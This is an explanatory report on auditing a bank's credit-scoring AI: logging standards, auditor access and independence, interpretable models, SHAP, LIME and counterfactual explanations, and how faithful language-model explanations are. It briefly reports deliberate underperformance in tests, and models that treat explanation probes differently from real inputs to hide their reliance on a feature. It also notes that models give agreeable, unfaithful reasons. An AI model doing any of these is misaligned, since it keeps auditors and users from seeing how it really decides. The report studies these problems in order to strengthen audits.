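National authorities can benefit from these powers too. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model the system uses, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for help. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

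### The logging standards

Two draft standards are meant to settle what belongs in a log. As Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical foundations. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the AI Act, so that following the European standard can create a presumption of conformity.

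Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* lists the European version of that standard at the same stage. CEN's entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave about six months for the Commission's review before the logging duty starts for credit scoring.

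The drafts are already useful as checklists. ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), an earlier draft of 24970, names three sources of events worth recording:

- normal operation, such as software errors and unusual inputs
- automatic monitoring, which may detect an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's behaviour
- people who oversee the system and intervene in it

The provider chooses which events to log according to risk, and must justify the choice in the technical documentation. The draft also says that developers can't fully know which events are important to log until the system is running, so the bank should expect to revise its list of events after the first few complaints.

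If a possible harm is irreversible, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which is stricter than the Act's six months. It is debatable whether this covers a family that loses a house because the bank wrongly refused a loan, but tying retention to the time it takes to notice harm makes more sense than a fixed number of months.

The draft's definition of traceability under Article 12 falls short of what the auditor needs. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", so that an authority or the provider can verify that the right version was running within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without containing the information she needs to recalculate one person's score.

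### What each form of access lets an auditor establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes three forms of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With *white-box* access, she can also examine the model's inner workings, such as a neural network's weights and the intermediate values it computes. *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model, including code, documents, data and the results of internal tests. Most discussion of auditors' access concerns the largest AI models, but these distinctions also apply to the bank.

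| Access | What the bank's auditor can establish | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a score changes when only the postcode changes | An unfair result for a rare combination of features that she never tried |
| Parameters and internal states | Whether any of the 500 trees uses the postcode, and where | Whether the training data left out a group of applicants, and how officers use the score |
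| Documents, data and staff | Whether the bank knew about a problem and ignored it, and why it chose these 20 features | Whether the documents describe the system that is actually running |

An auditor who can only query the model cannot, in practice, test every possible applicant. Even if each of the 20 features had only five possible values, there would be about 95 trillion different applicants, and testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take some 3,000 years. If she has the parameters, a simple program can list every test in the 500 trees within seconds. This shortcut doesn't work for large neural networks, but white-box access still lets auditors attack the model more effectively, study more closely how it works and experiment with further training.

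*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query a system, should be the minimum for any audit. Queries produce concrete evidence about the specific system, whereas documents can be out of date or flattering. Queries also work for any kind of model, and an auditor can easily send thousands of them. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since the minimum level of access needn't be sufficient.

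However, the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor is querying the system in use. A bank could connect her to a cleaned-up copy, and she would need logs of real decisions to detect it. If she resubmits 200 logged applications and the scores differ from those in the log, she is probably querying the wrong model.

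Outside examiners still had limited access to the most advanced models at the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties can often only query a model, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion. It says that examiners may need versions of the model with weaker safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and non-public information about training and monitoring. Without a version that has weaker safeguards, an examiner may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards block.

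*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and says companies could clearly provide the second today. The third includes white-box access and would probably give examiners more than 20 working days. On models whose weights anyone can download, white-box access has proved the most useful kind for uncovering harmful behaviour and deliberate underperformance in tests. Outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models, so its value there is a reasonable extrapolation.

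Our bank has much less reason than these developers to withhold its model's parameters. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model gets a very expensive and possibly dangerous product, while the bank's 500 trees would mostly interest competitors and applicants who want to game the score. The bank should therefore give its auditor the parameters by default, although the data in its archive is more sensitive.

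### Privacy, trade secrets and security

At 1,000 applications a month, five years of logs contain the financial details of up to 60,000 people. The same records that let the auditor reproduce a decision would be very useful to a fraudster. Keeping them longer helps the auditor but increases the damage from a leak, and data protection law doesn't let the bank keep personal data just in case it becomes useful.

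Altering the data to protect applicants' privacy can make the scores harder to check. If the bank rounds incomes to the nearest €500, a recalculated score may come out at 479 when the original was 485, and the auditor can't tell whether rounding or a real error caused the difference. It is better to replace names and account numbers with codes and leave the 20 features unchanged. Someone who knows an applicant well might still recognise them from those values, so access has to stay restricted.

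One common arrangement is a secure enclave, a closed computing environment where the auditor runs her own programs on the bank's data. She can take out totals and test results but not the records, and a confidentiality agreement covers what she remembers. For public reports, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors read the unredacted version and attest that the redactions in the published one are reasonable. Readers then don't have to rely on the company's claim that a redacted page contains a trade secret.

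Authorities have similar duties under Article 78 of the AI Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. So a company can't withhold information from a supervisory authority merely because it is confidential, just as it can't use a trade secret to avoid court scrutiny when an applicant asks for the reasons for a decision.

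Because the bank runs the enclave, its staff might see which questions the auditor asks, or prepare the data before she arrives. Two precautions take little effort. She should choose her sample on the day of the visit, and the bank should send her the model file's digital fingerprint whenever it puts a new version into service. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing about the model, but she can use it years later to confirm that she is looking at the original.

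Fingerprints can also protect the logs. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident records among their checks. One way to create them is to store each entry's fingerprint in the next entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The chain also makes it hard to delete an applicant's data when the law requires it. The bank could encrypt each applicant's values with a separate key and destroy the key when deletion is due. This would make the values unreadable and leave the chain intact, but the bank's lawyers would have to confirm that it counts as deletion.

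### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still be reluctant to use it if the bank can replace her next year. Even an honest auditor may test the areas where she expects few problems, or accept an explanation she would have questioned elsewhere. The temptation grows if her firm also sells the bank advice. If the firm earns €80,000 from the audit and €400,000 from consulting (invented figures), a critical report puts much more than the audit fee at risk.

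The AI Act partly addresses this problem through its rules for *notified bodies*, the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones, before launch. These bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not do consulting work that could compromise their judgement. But the provider can usually choose its notified body, so a body with a reputation for leniency could attract more business.

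Some rules make it harder for providers to shop around for an examiner. A provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses to approve a provider's quality management system must inform the others. For some systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, the July 2026 amendments make the Commission responsible for any required outside assessment, which it entrusts to a notified body. The provider still pays, but it no longer picks the examiner. Removing that choice seems more important than changing who pays, because an auditor has little reason to please a client who can't choose her again.

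The bank can copy this idea, even though none of these rules apply to it because its model needs no notified body. It could ask its supervisor or a consumer organisation to pick the auditor from a list of qualified firms, appoint her for a fixed four years at a fee agreed in advance, and exclude her firm from other work for the bank. The contract should let her take unresolved findings to the supervisor and prevent the bank from dismissing her over them. An audit on these terms will cost more than an ordinary one, and some firms will decline because consulting pays better.

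Readers also need to know who the auditor was and what she saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors, so the public cannot judge their independence. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. If the bank's auditor reports that she "found no evidence of discrimination", this is fairly reassuring when she has examined the training data and every version of the model, but much less so when she has only sent 5,000 queries to a copy that the bank set up for her.

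## Choosing an explanation method and justifying the choice

Before the bank compares explanation methods, it has to decide whether to keep its 500-tree model or replace it with one that people can read, such as a linear model. In a readable model, the reasons for a score are part of the calculation, so the auditor would not have to check whether the explanations match the model.

### The case for a readable model

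Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. An explanation can't match a black box perfectly. If it did, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and its readers can't tell which cases those are.

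An explanation can also reproduce a system's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear formula that included race, and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula can mimic the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Similarly, a formula based on postcodes might reproduce most of a bank's scores even if the bank's model uses only income.

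Rudin's other arguments are practical. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts about as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is much easier with a readable model.

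The claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for explanations that are supposed to stand in for the whole model. "With debt payments at 24% of your income, your score would have been 503" is a statement about one input, and the bank can check it by running the model. It can be exactly true and still leave out almost everything else, so the danger lies in what people infer from it.

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as other models, and are preferable when they are. But they consider it "often a severe limitation" to allow only interpretable models. If a separate method produces the explanations, developers can use whichever model predicts best and give different people different kinds of explanation.

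How convincing this argument is depends on the type of data. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a simple formula over pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. The argument is more convincing for a loan application, which consists of 20 values that already have names.

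### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Readable models can be nonlinear. An *additive model* has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so debt might not count against an applicant up to 20% of income, then count increasingly above that. The bank could get one by changing a single setting to limit each tree to one question instead of the current three. Each tree would then depend on a single feature, and all the trees that test debt would add up to one curve for debt. The whole model would fit on 20 charts. It couldn't express combinations, such as a missed payment that matters more when debt is high, unless the developers added terms for pairs of features.

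Linear models tend to be less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on credit data, in which models that combine many smaller ones consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC, the measure in the bank's instructions for use, is how often the model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid.

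In *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model for tables, a leaderboard covering 98 classification datasets also puts the boosted-tree program LightGBM above the best linear entry, by 194 Elo points. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%, as Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabArena*. A lead of 194 means that LightGBM should do better than the linear entry on about three datasets in four. The top entry, which its developers trained in advance on other tables, should beat LightGBM on about four in five. But Elo ratings count a tiny win the same as a large one, so a bank can't use them to estimate what it would lose by choosing a lower-rated model.

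Additive models come much closer. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested one that includes terms for pairs of features. Across 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at each of two kinds of classification. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an even smaller gap on health data, where an additive model called the explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430 and the best boosted-tree model reached 0.8439. The additive model also took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while one of the newer pretrained models took 19 minutes. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither type consistently better, though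 neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features.

Additive models may also cope better with unfamiliar cases, which matters to a bank that occasionally gets an applicant unlike any in its records. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed regions from datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the removed regions. In 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. Its average advantage was about 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction, but two datasets account for much of this, and the median advantage was about half the average. All 22 datasets involved predicting a quantity from purely numerical data, so the result may not apply to predicting defaults.

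Some evidence goes against Rudin's claim that simple models keep up with complex ones. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), boosted trees did best, while logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.551, where guessing gets 0.5. A result that close to guessing suggests that the raw company ratios suited a linear model very badly. However, Rudin's claim applies to well-prepared data, and the comparison didn't include an additive model.

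The bank should therefore expect to lose several points with a linear model and perhaps very little with an additive one, but it still has to measure the loss on its own loans. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. The characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would perform best, so the bank has to try several. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

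The bank should also check that people can actually read its "readable" candidate. The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes every pair of features. With 20 features, it would have 20 curves and 190 charts for pairs, too many for a credit officer to look through. If the bank thinks people can manage ten pairs, it should limit the model to ten and measure the accuracy of that version.

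Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are. The bank should adopt the weaker rule, even though no law imposes it, because it forces the developers to build a serious alternative and gives an auditor an accuracy figure to dispute. The bank should also decide beforehand how large an accuracy gap would justify the black box, since any gap can look important to the team that built the more accurate model.

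### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations work

If the bank keeps the boosted trees, it needs a post-hoc explanation method. The three main ones all run altered applications through the model and record the scores, but they summarise the results differently.

**LIME** approximates the model with a simple formula that is valid only near one applicant:

1. Create several thousand altered copies of the application, for instance with different debt and income.
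2. Run the model on each copy z to get its score f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real application x: w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ determines how far "near" extends.
4. Find the linear formula g, usually with only a few features, that makes the weighted error Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.
5. Report the weights in g as the explanation.

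The width can change the answer. Suppose the applicant's debt is 30% of his income, and the model would score him 485 with debt above 25% and 503 otherwise. If LIME uses only copies with debt between 27% and 33%, all of them score 485, and it assigns debt no effect. If it gives equal weight to copies spread evenly between 10% and 50%, it estimates that each percentage point of debt lowers the score by about 0.6 points. By that estimate, lowering his debt to 24% would add about four points, but it would actually add 18. Boosted trees consist entirely of steps like this, so the problem isn't unusual.

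Another choice is how to measure distance. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) follows the same basic steps but replaces LIME's usual distance measure with a statistical one.

**SHAP** divides the gap between one score and the average score among the features, using a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains of a group. Take a small invented model with two features, income and account balance, and scores from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.60. It is 0.50 if we know only this applicant's income, 0.45 if we know only her balance, and 0.30 if we know both. How much of the drop is due to income depends on which feature we reveal first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

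| Order | Income's share | Balance's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Balance first | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The shares add up to −0.30, which is exactly the gap between her score and the average. For any number of features d, the share of feature j is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

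Here S runs through every set of features that excludes j, s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 such sets. A faster algorithm calculates exact values for tree models, and Mestre and colleagues report a running time of under 50 milliseconds for their fraud model with 250 trees.

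The usual version of SHAP treats a feature as unknown by filling in values from other people. To find v(S) when only the applicant's income is known, it combines her income with balances from many other applicants and averages the scores. With 20 features, this creates people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary, but those scores still count towards the shares.

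To find a **counterfactual explanation**, the software searches the altered applications x′ that score at least 500 for the one with the smallest distance D(x, x′) from the real application x. The bank has to decide which features may change and how to compare different kinds of change, since six percentage points of debt and one missed payment have no natural common scale. A common solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between applicants. Different scales can produce different advice, even though all of it is true.

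### Where natural readings go wrong

People can draw false conclusions even from explanations that the bank has computed perfectly. Günther and colleagues show this with a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and tells her that it would have approved her with $14,000. She works out that if she can raise her income to $55,000, she will be able to save $5,000 a year and reach the target at 34.

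Her plan relies on two assumptions that the bank never stated. The first is that exceeding the target won't hurt, so $15,000 would be fine too. The second is that the target will still hold when her other features change, although by then she will be two years older and have a higher income. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. All three assumptions can be false for a model made of many trees. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, which also combines many trees, trained to predict who has a high income. One person gets a favourable prediction by working a certain number of extra hours, but loses it by working a little more.

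The bank can guarantee part of the first assumption during training by requiring that the score never falls when debt falls or the balance rises. This makes the model somewhat less flexible, but a lender would have trouble defending a model that lowers someone's score for saving. The second assumption is harder to guarantee, because in real life many features change at once.

SHAP values lead people astray in a different way. As mentioned earlier, a patient's SHAP values for age can seem to rise with age while the predicted risk falls. An invented heart disease model with two features shows how. Half of all patients are old, and a fifth have chest pain during exercise (equally common among young and old). The model predicts these risks:

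| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | 10% | 50% |
| Chest pain | 90% | 80% |

The average risk is 41%. For patients with chest pain, the SHAP calculation gives these shares, in percentage points:

| | Share of age | Share of chest pain | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | −5 | +54 | 90% |
| Old | +5 | +34 | 80% |

The patient's predicted risk would be ten points lower if he were older, but a doctor who looks only at the column for age will conclude that it would be higher. Age raises the risk for most patients, and SHAP averages over them. For patients with chest pain, the predicted risk falls with age, but this shows up mainly in the share attributed to chest pain, which drops by 20 points. Each row still adds up correctly.

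This can't happen in an additive model, where a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve relative to the average and so doesn't depend on any other feature. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy for models that people can understand without it.

### What an explanation reveals about a complex model

Günther and colleagues also prove results about how much an explanation can reveal in principle. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model could behave for other inputs. To test this, they measure how well the models that fit the explanation could match random labels on a random sample of people. If these models can match the labels as well as all the models that were possible before the explanation was given, the explanation is not informative.

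By this standard, a counterfactual alone is uninformative when the model could be any continuous function. Whatever scores we assign to any number of other applicants, some continuous function produces those scores and also fits the refused applicant and her counterfactual, because a continuous function can bend to pass through the extra points. Knowing that the score never falls as one feature increases from the counterfactual onwards doesn't help either, because that covers only a single line, and other applicants almost never lie on it.

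The counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a *region of stability*, a range for each feature within which the bank would still approve the loan. This rules out every model that would refuse someone inside the region. The equivalent for SHAP is a group of similar people and a tolerance for each feature. Each person's SHAP value for a feature differs from the applicant's by no more than that feature's tolerance. Since the SHAP values add up to the score, nobody's score in the group can differ from the applicant's by more than the sum of the tolerances.

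An explanation can be informative under the theorem even if an officer would learn very little from it about similar applicants. Suppose a model with 20 features gives an applicant a score of 0.30, and every SHAP value is stable to within 0.01. The tolerances add up to 0.20, so similar applicants could score anywhere between 0.10 and 0.50. The theorem is a reason for the bank to report stability, but the bank should judge for itself whether the reported region is large enough to be useful.

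The negative result also concerns what an explanation guarantees when nothing is assumed about the model. Real credit models are often much smoother than the worst case, but the applicant can't know whether the bank's model is, while the bank can check.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that providers do the checking and put the result into words. Their explanation card for a loan comes from a dataset of German loans from the time of the Deutschmark. It tells an applicant four things:

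- The system refused her because she has no savings, and she should open a savings account and build up 100 marks.
- This advice holds as long as she has more than 100 marks and doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change in something else, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, could alter the decision.
- The system refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason and gives them the same advice.

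The second item is the most useful. An applicant who wants to look creditworthy might well open a checking account, and without the card she wouldn't know that this could invalidate the advice. The card is also useful to the bank, because a lender who reads that having a checking account may lead to a loan being refused should ask the developers why the model behaves so oddly.

The ranges are easy to find because the model behind this card is a single decision tree. The software follows the branches to the end point that the approved version of the application reaches, and the questions along the way give the limits for each feature. To find people who should get the same advice, it looks for refused applicants whom the same change would move into the approved region.

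The bank could have read a single decision tree directly, but with 500 trees it has no single end point to look up. It could instead alter the applicant's other features 10,000 times within realistic limits and report the range in which every altered version passed. This would be good evidence but not a guarantee. An invented example of the result for the bank's applicant might read: "This holds if your income stays between €2,100 and €3,400 and you keep your job. If you move house, the result may be different." A statement like this could replace the vaguer warning in the bank's letter that the advice is not a promise.

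The card for SHAP relies on the possibility that a model may be nearly additive in one neighbourhood even if it isn't overall. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model fits well there if each feature's SHAP values depend almost entirely on that feature. But their bound multiplies the leftover variance by the square of the number of features. With 20 features, guaranteeing a typical error of at most five points would require the leftover spread of each SHAP value to be no more than a quarter of a point. The bank would do better to fit the additive model and measure its error directly.

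If the region of stability is so small that nobody could realistically stay within it, the bank should leave the advice off the card and give only the reasons for the refusal, even if this disappoints the applicant.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular explanation methods often identify different features as most important for the same output, and that practitioners tended to resolve these conflicts with their own rules of thumb.

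Later research has made it clearer that a provider doesn't even need a second method to get a different answer. Among the work that Günther and colleagues cite is a 2025 paper showing that SHAP is sensitive to how developers represent the features. The comparison group matters as well, and this is easiest to see in the linear model from the first section, which subtracts 3 points for each percent of income that goes on debt and 40 for each missed payment. Take an applicant with debt payments at 30% and one missed payment (the averages are invented):

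| Comparison group | Average debt payments | Average missed payments | Debt's share | Missed payment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 22% | 0.2 | −24 | −32 |
| Approved applicants | 15% | 0.05 | −45 | −38 |

A rejected loan applicant's main problem can be a missed payment when he is compared with all applicants, but his debt when he is compared with approved ones. Both explanations can be exactly right, even for a model simple enough to calculate by hand, because they use different comparisons. Disagreement between methods therefore doesn't prove that one is faulty, and it would make little sense to settle it by a vote. Methods can also agree and be wrong. LIME and SHAP, for example, both feed the model artificial cases, which can lead them to the same error.

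This gives a provider a lot of freedom. Suppose the bank's SHAP values show −32 for the applicant's postcode, which would make it the second most important reason and raise questions about discrimination. If the developers replace the postcode with four features, such as region and average local income, each might get about −8. None of them would make the list of four main reasons, although the model treats the applicant exactly as before. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the one whose reasons "make the most sense" may produce a flattering explanation without meaning to.

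Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP and train models with unstable counterfactuals. The artificial cases used to produce an explanation are a weak point, because a model that can tell them apart from real applicants can treat them differently. It might use the postcode for real applicants but ignore it for the artificial cases, so that the postcode's influence doesn't appear in the explanation.

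The bank can limit this freedom without solving the underlying problem:

- It fixes the method, the comparison group and all other settings before anyone sees explanations for real applicants, and uses the same settings for everyone.
- It groups closely related features and reports their combined share.
- It lets the auditor recompute 200 refusals with a different comparison group and count how often the main reason changes.

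If the main reason changes in 5 of the 200 cases, the bank has little to worry about. If it changes in 80, the letters should name both candidate reasons without calling either the main one. Checking whether an explanation matches the model at all requires separate statistical tests.

### Matching methods to questions

Because the methods are suited to different questions, the bank will probably need more than one. Mestre and colleagues also recommend combining methods for their fraud model, with SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals only when a customer disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews it, and a weekly set of simplified rules for compliance staff.

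The division of labour is sensible, but the ranking behind it depends on how the scores are weighted. SHAP narrowly beats counterfactuals overall, by 3.82 to 3.80, only because the scores for compliance and for users are multiplied to reflect high stakes. Counterfactuals already have the highest possible user score, so the second multiplier can't raise it. Without the multipliers, counterfactuals would win by 3.66 to 3.50. The recommendation still holds because SHAP is faster, which is a better reason for it than either total.

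For our bank, the match might look like this:

| Question | Method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Officer: which features lowered this score most? | SHAP with a fixed comparison group | The shares don't predict what a change would do |
| Officer: would he have passed without the missed payment? | Recalculate the score with that value changed | Related values, such as the date of the last missed payment, have to change too |
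| Applicant: why did you refuse me? | The largest SHAP shares, in words | A reason can vanish if its features are split up |
| Applicant: what could I change? | Counterfactual with its region of stability | Leave it out if the region is tiny |
| Auditor: how does the score react to debt? | One curve for each of several thousand real applicants, varying only debt | An average curve can hide opposite effects |
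| Auditor: does the model use the postcode? | List the tests in all 500 trees | Other features can stand in for the postcode |
| Public: what does the bank reward and penalise? | A few simplified rules, labelled as an approximation | Publish how often the rules and the model disagree |

LIME doesn't appear because exact SHAP values are available for boosted trees and don't depend on a choice of width. LIME is more useful for models where SHAP takes too long. The importance scores built into boosted-tree software don't appear either because, although they rank the features, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that they don't show how a feature influences a prediction and that they miss interactions between features. None of these methods can be applied directly to the reasons a chatbot writes about its own answers.

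### A sample justification

The AI Act's technical documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, so the bank has to write its justification down in any case. A short version could look like this (all figures are invented):

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Options considered | "We trained three models on loans from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on 8,000 loans from 2024. AUC was 75.0 for boosted trees, 73.6 for an additive model with ten pairs of features and 71.2 for a linear model. For explanations, we compared LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals." |
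| Reason for the choice of model | "Before the test, we decided to use a black box only if it gained more than one point of AUC. It gained 1.4 (95% interval: 0.6 to 2.2). If we approved the same number of loans with the additive model, we would expect about 25 more defaults a year, costing around €150,000." |
| Reason for the choice of explanations | "Officers need the main reasons for a score, and SHAP calculates these exactly for tree models. Applicants need to know what would have changed the result, so they also get a counterfactual. We rejected LIME because the main reason changed in 31% of cases when we doubled the width." |
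| Known limits | "SHAP shares do not show what would happen if a feature changed, and they depend partly on artificial applicants. Our comparison group is everyone who applied in the past 12 months. If we compare with approved applicants instead, the main reason changes in 9% of refusals. In 14% of refusals, we found no counterfactual with a useful region of stability, and the letter gives no advice." |
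| Effect on performance | "The explanations do not alter the scores and add 0.1 seconds per application. We require that the score never falls when debt falls, which lowered AUC by 0.1. This is included in the figure of 75.0." |
| Review | "We will repeat the comparison each time we retrain, and switch to the additive model if the gap is one point or less." |

The table is useful mainly because it gives an auditor specific claims to dispute, which she wouldn't have if the bank had written only that it chose "a state-of-the-art model with SHAP explanations". She will probably start with the interval, which extends below the bank's own limit of one point, so the bank can't be confident that the black box meets the requirement it set. Testing on more loans would narrow the interval. She might also ask how long the developers spent improving each model, because neglecting the alternative makes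 any black box look necessary. And she should ask whether €150,000 a year outweighs the drawbacks of the explanations, including the audits, the complaints about misleading reasons and the 14% of refused applicants who get no advice.

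## Explanations produced by language models

The bank's customer chatbot runs on a language model, which writes its answers one small piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Suppose a customer asks whether he can repay his loan early. The chatbot says he can, for a 1% fee, and links to the loan terms. When he asks why it gave that answer, it gives a sensible reason. The model wrote this reason the same way it wrote the answer, whereas SHAP calculates its explanation of a credit score from the scoring model's behaviour. The chatbot's reason can therefore sound right even if it had no influence on the answer.

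### Why the methods for tables fit poorly

The credit model takes 20 named values and returns one number. The chatbot's input might be 2,000 words long, including the bank's standing instructions, the documents its software looked up and the conversation so far. SHAP already has to consider over half a million feature sets for the credit model. If every word of the chatbot's input counts as a feature, the number of sets has about 600 digits. Developers can work with a sample of these sets, or treat whole passages as single features, but each trial still requires running a very large model again.

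The output is also a problem, because SHAP and LIME need a number to explain and a language model produces text. Dehghani addresses this by altering a prompt a few dozen times, measuring how far the model's answers shift each time, and fitting a LIME-style formula to the results. This produces a heatmap that highlights the most influential words. For our customer, it might highlight only words he could have guessed were influential, such as "repay" and "early".

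Altering the input is also less informative for a language model than for a credit model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change the answer, and that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. A model may also still label a review as positive with every positive word deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training. A deleted word can therefore look important when the answer changed only because the sentence became odd, or unimportant when the answer stayed the same only because the model guessed.

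### Four things a user may see

Since a language model can write its own explanation, most products simply let it. The user may see a reason, step-by-step reasoning, sources or a level of confidence, and each of these makes a different claim that needs its own test:

| What the user sees | What would make it faithful | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated reason ("There is a fee because your interest rate is fixed") | The fact it names influenced the answer, and it leaves out nothing decisive | Change the fact and ask again, or check whether the reason helps people predict other answers |
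| Visible step-by-step reasoning, also called a *chain of thought* | It includes whatever influenced the answer | Add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Cited sources | The model used the source. It should also support the claim, which is a separate matter | Remove the source and ask again. To check support, compare the claim with the cited passage |
| A stated confidence ("I'm 90% sure") | About 90% of such answers are right | Compare the stated figures with the share of correct answers |

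### Testing a stated reason

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several grounds for doubting the explanations that language models give for their answers. A model has no record of how it arrived at its answer, so it can't look up the cause. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Developers also train models to be helpful and agreeable, which favours explanations that people like.

Even so, the reasons contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person described in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The model answered and gave its reason. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two features. It did this once without seeing the reason and once after seeing it. The researchers calculated how much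 of the possible improvement the reason delivered:

gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the reason and 84% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 16%, a gain of 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons also improved the predictions more than reasons other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This is hard to explain if the reasons are only plausible stories.

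But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car drive on.

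On the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no noticeable effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations come mostly from the models' difficulty in putting the relevant factors into words, not from hidden social bias. That is only mildly reassuring for a bank, since its officers would ask about things like education and occupation.

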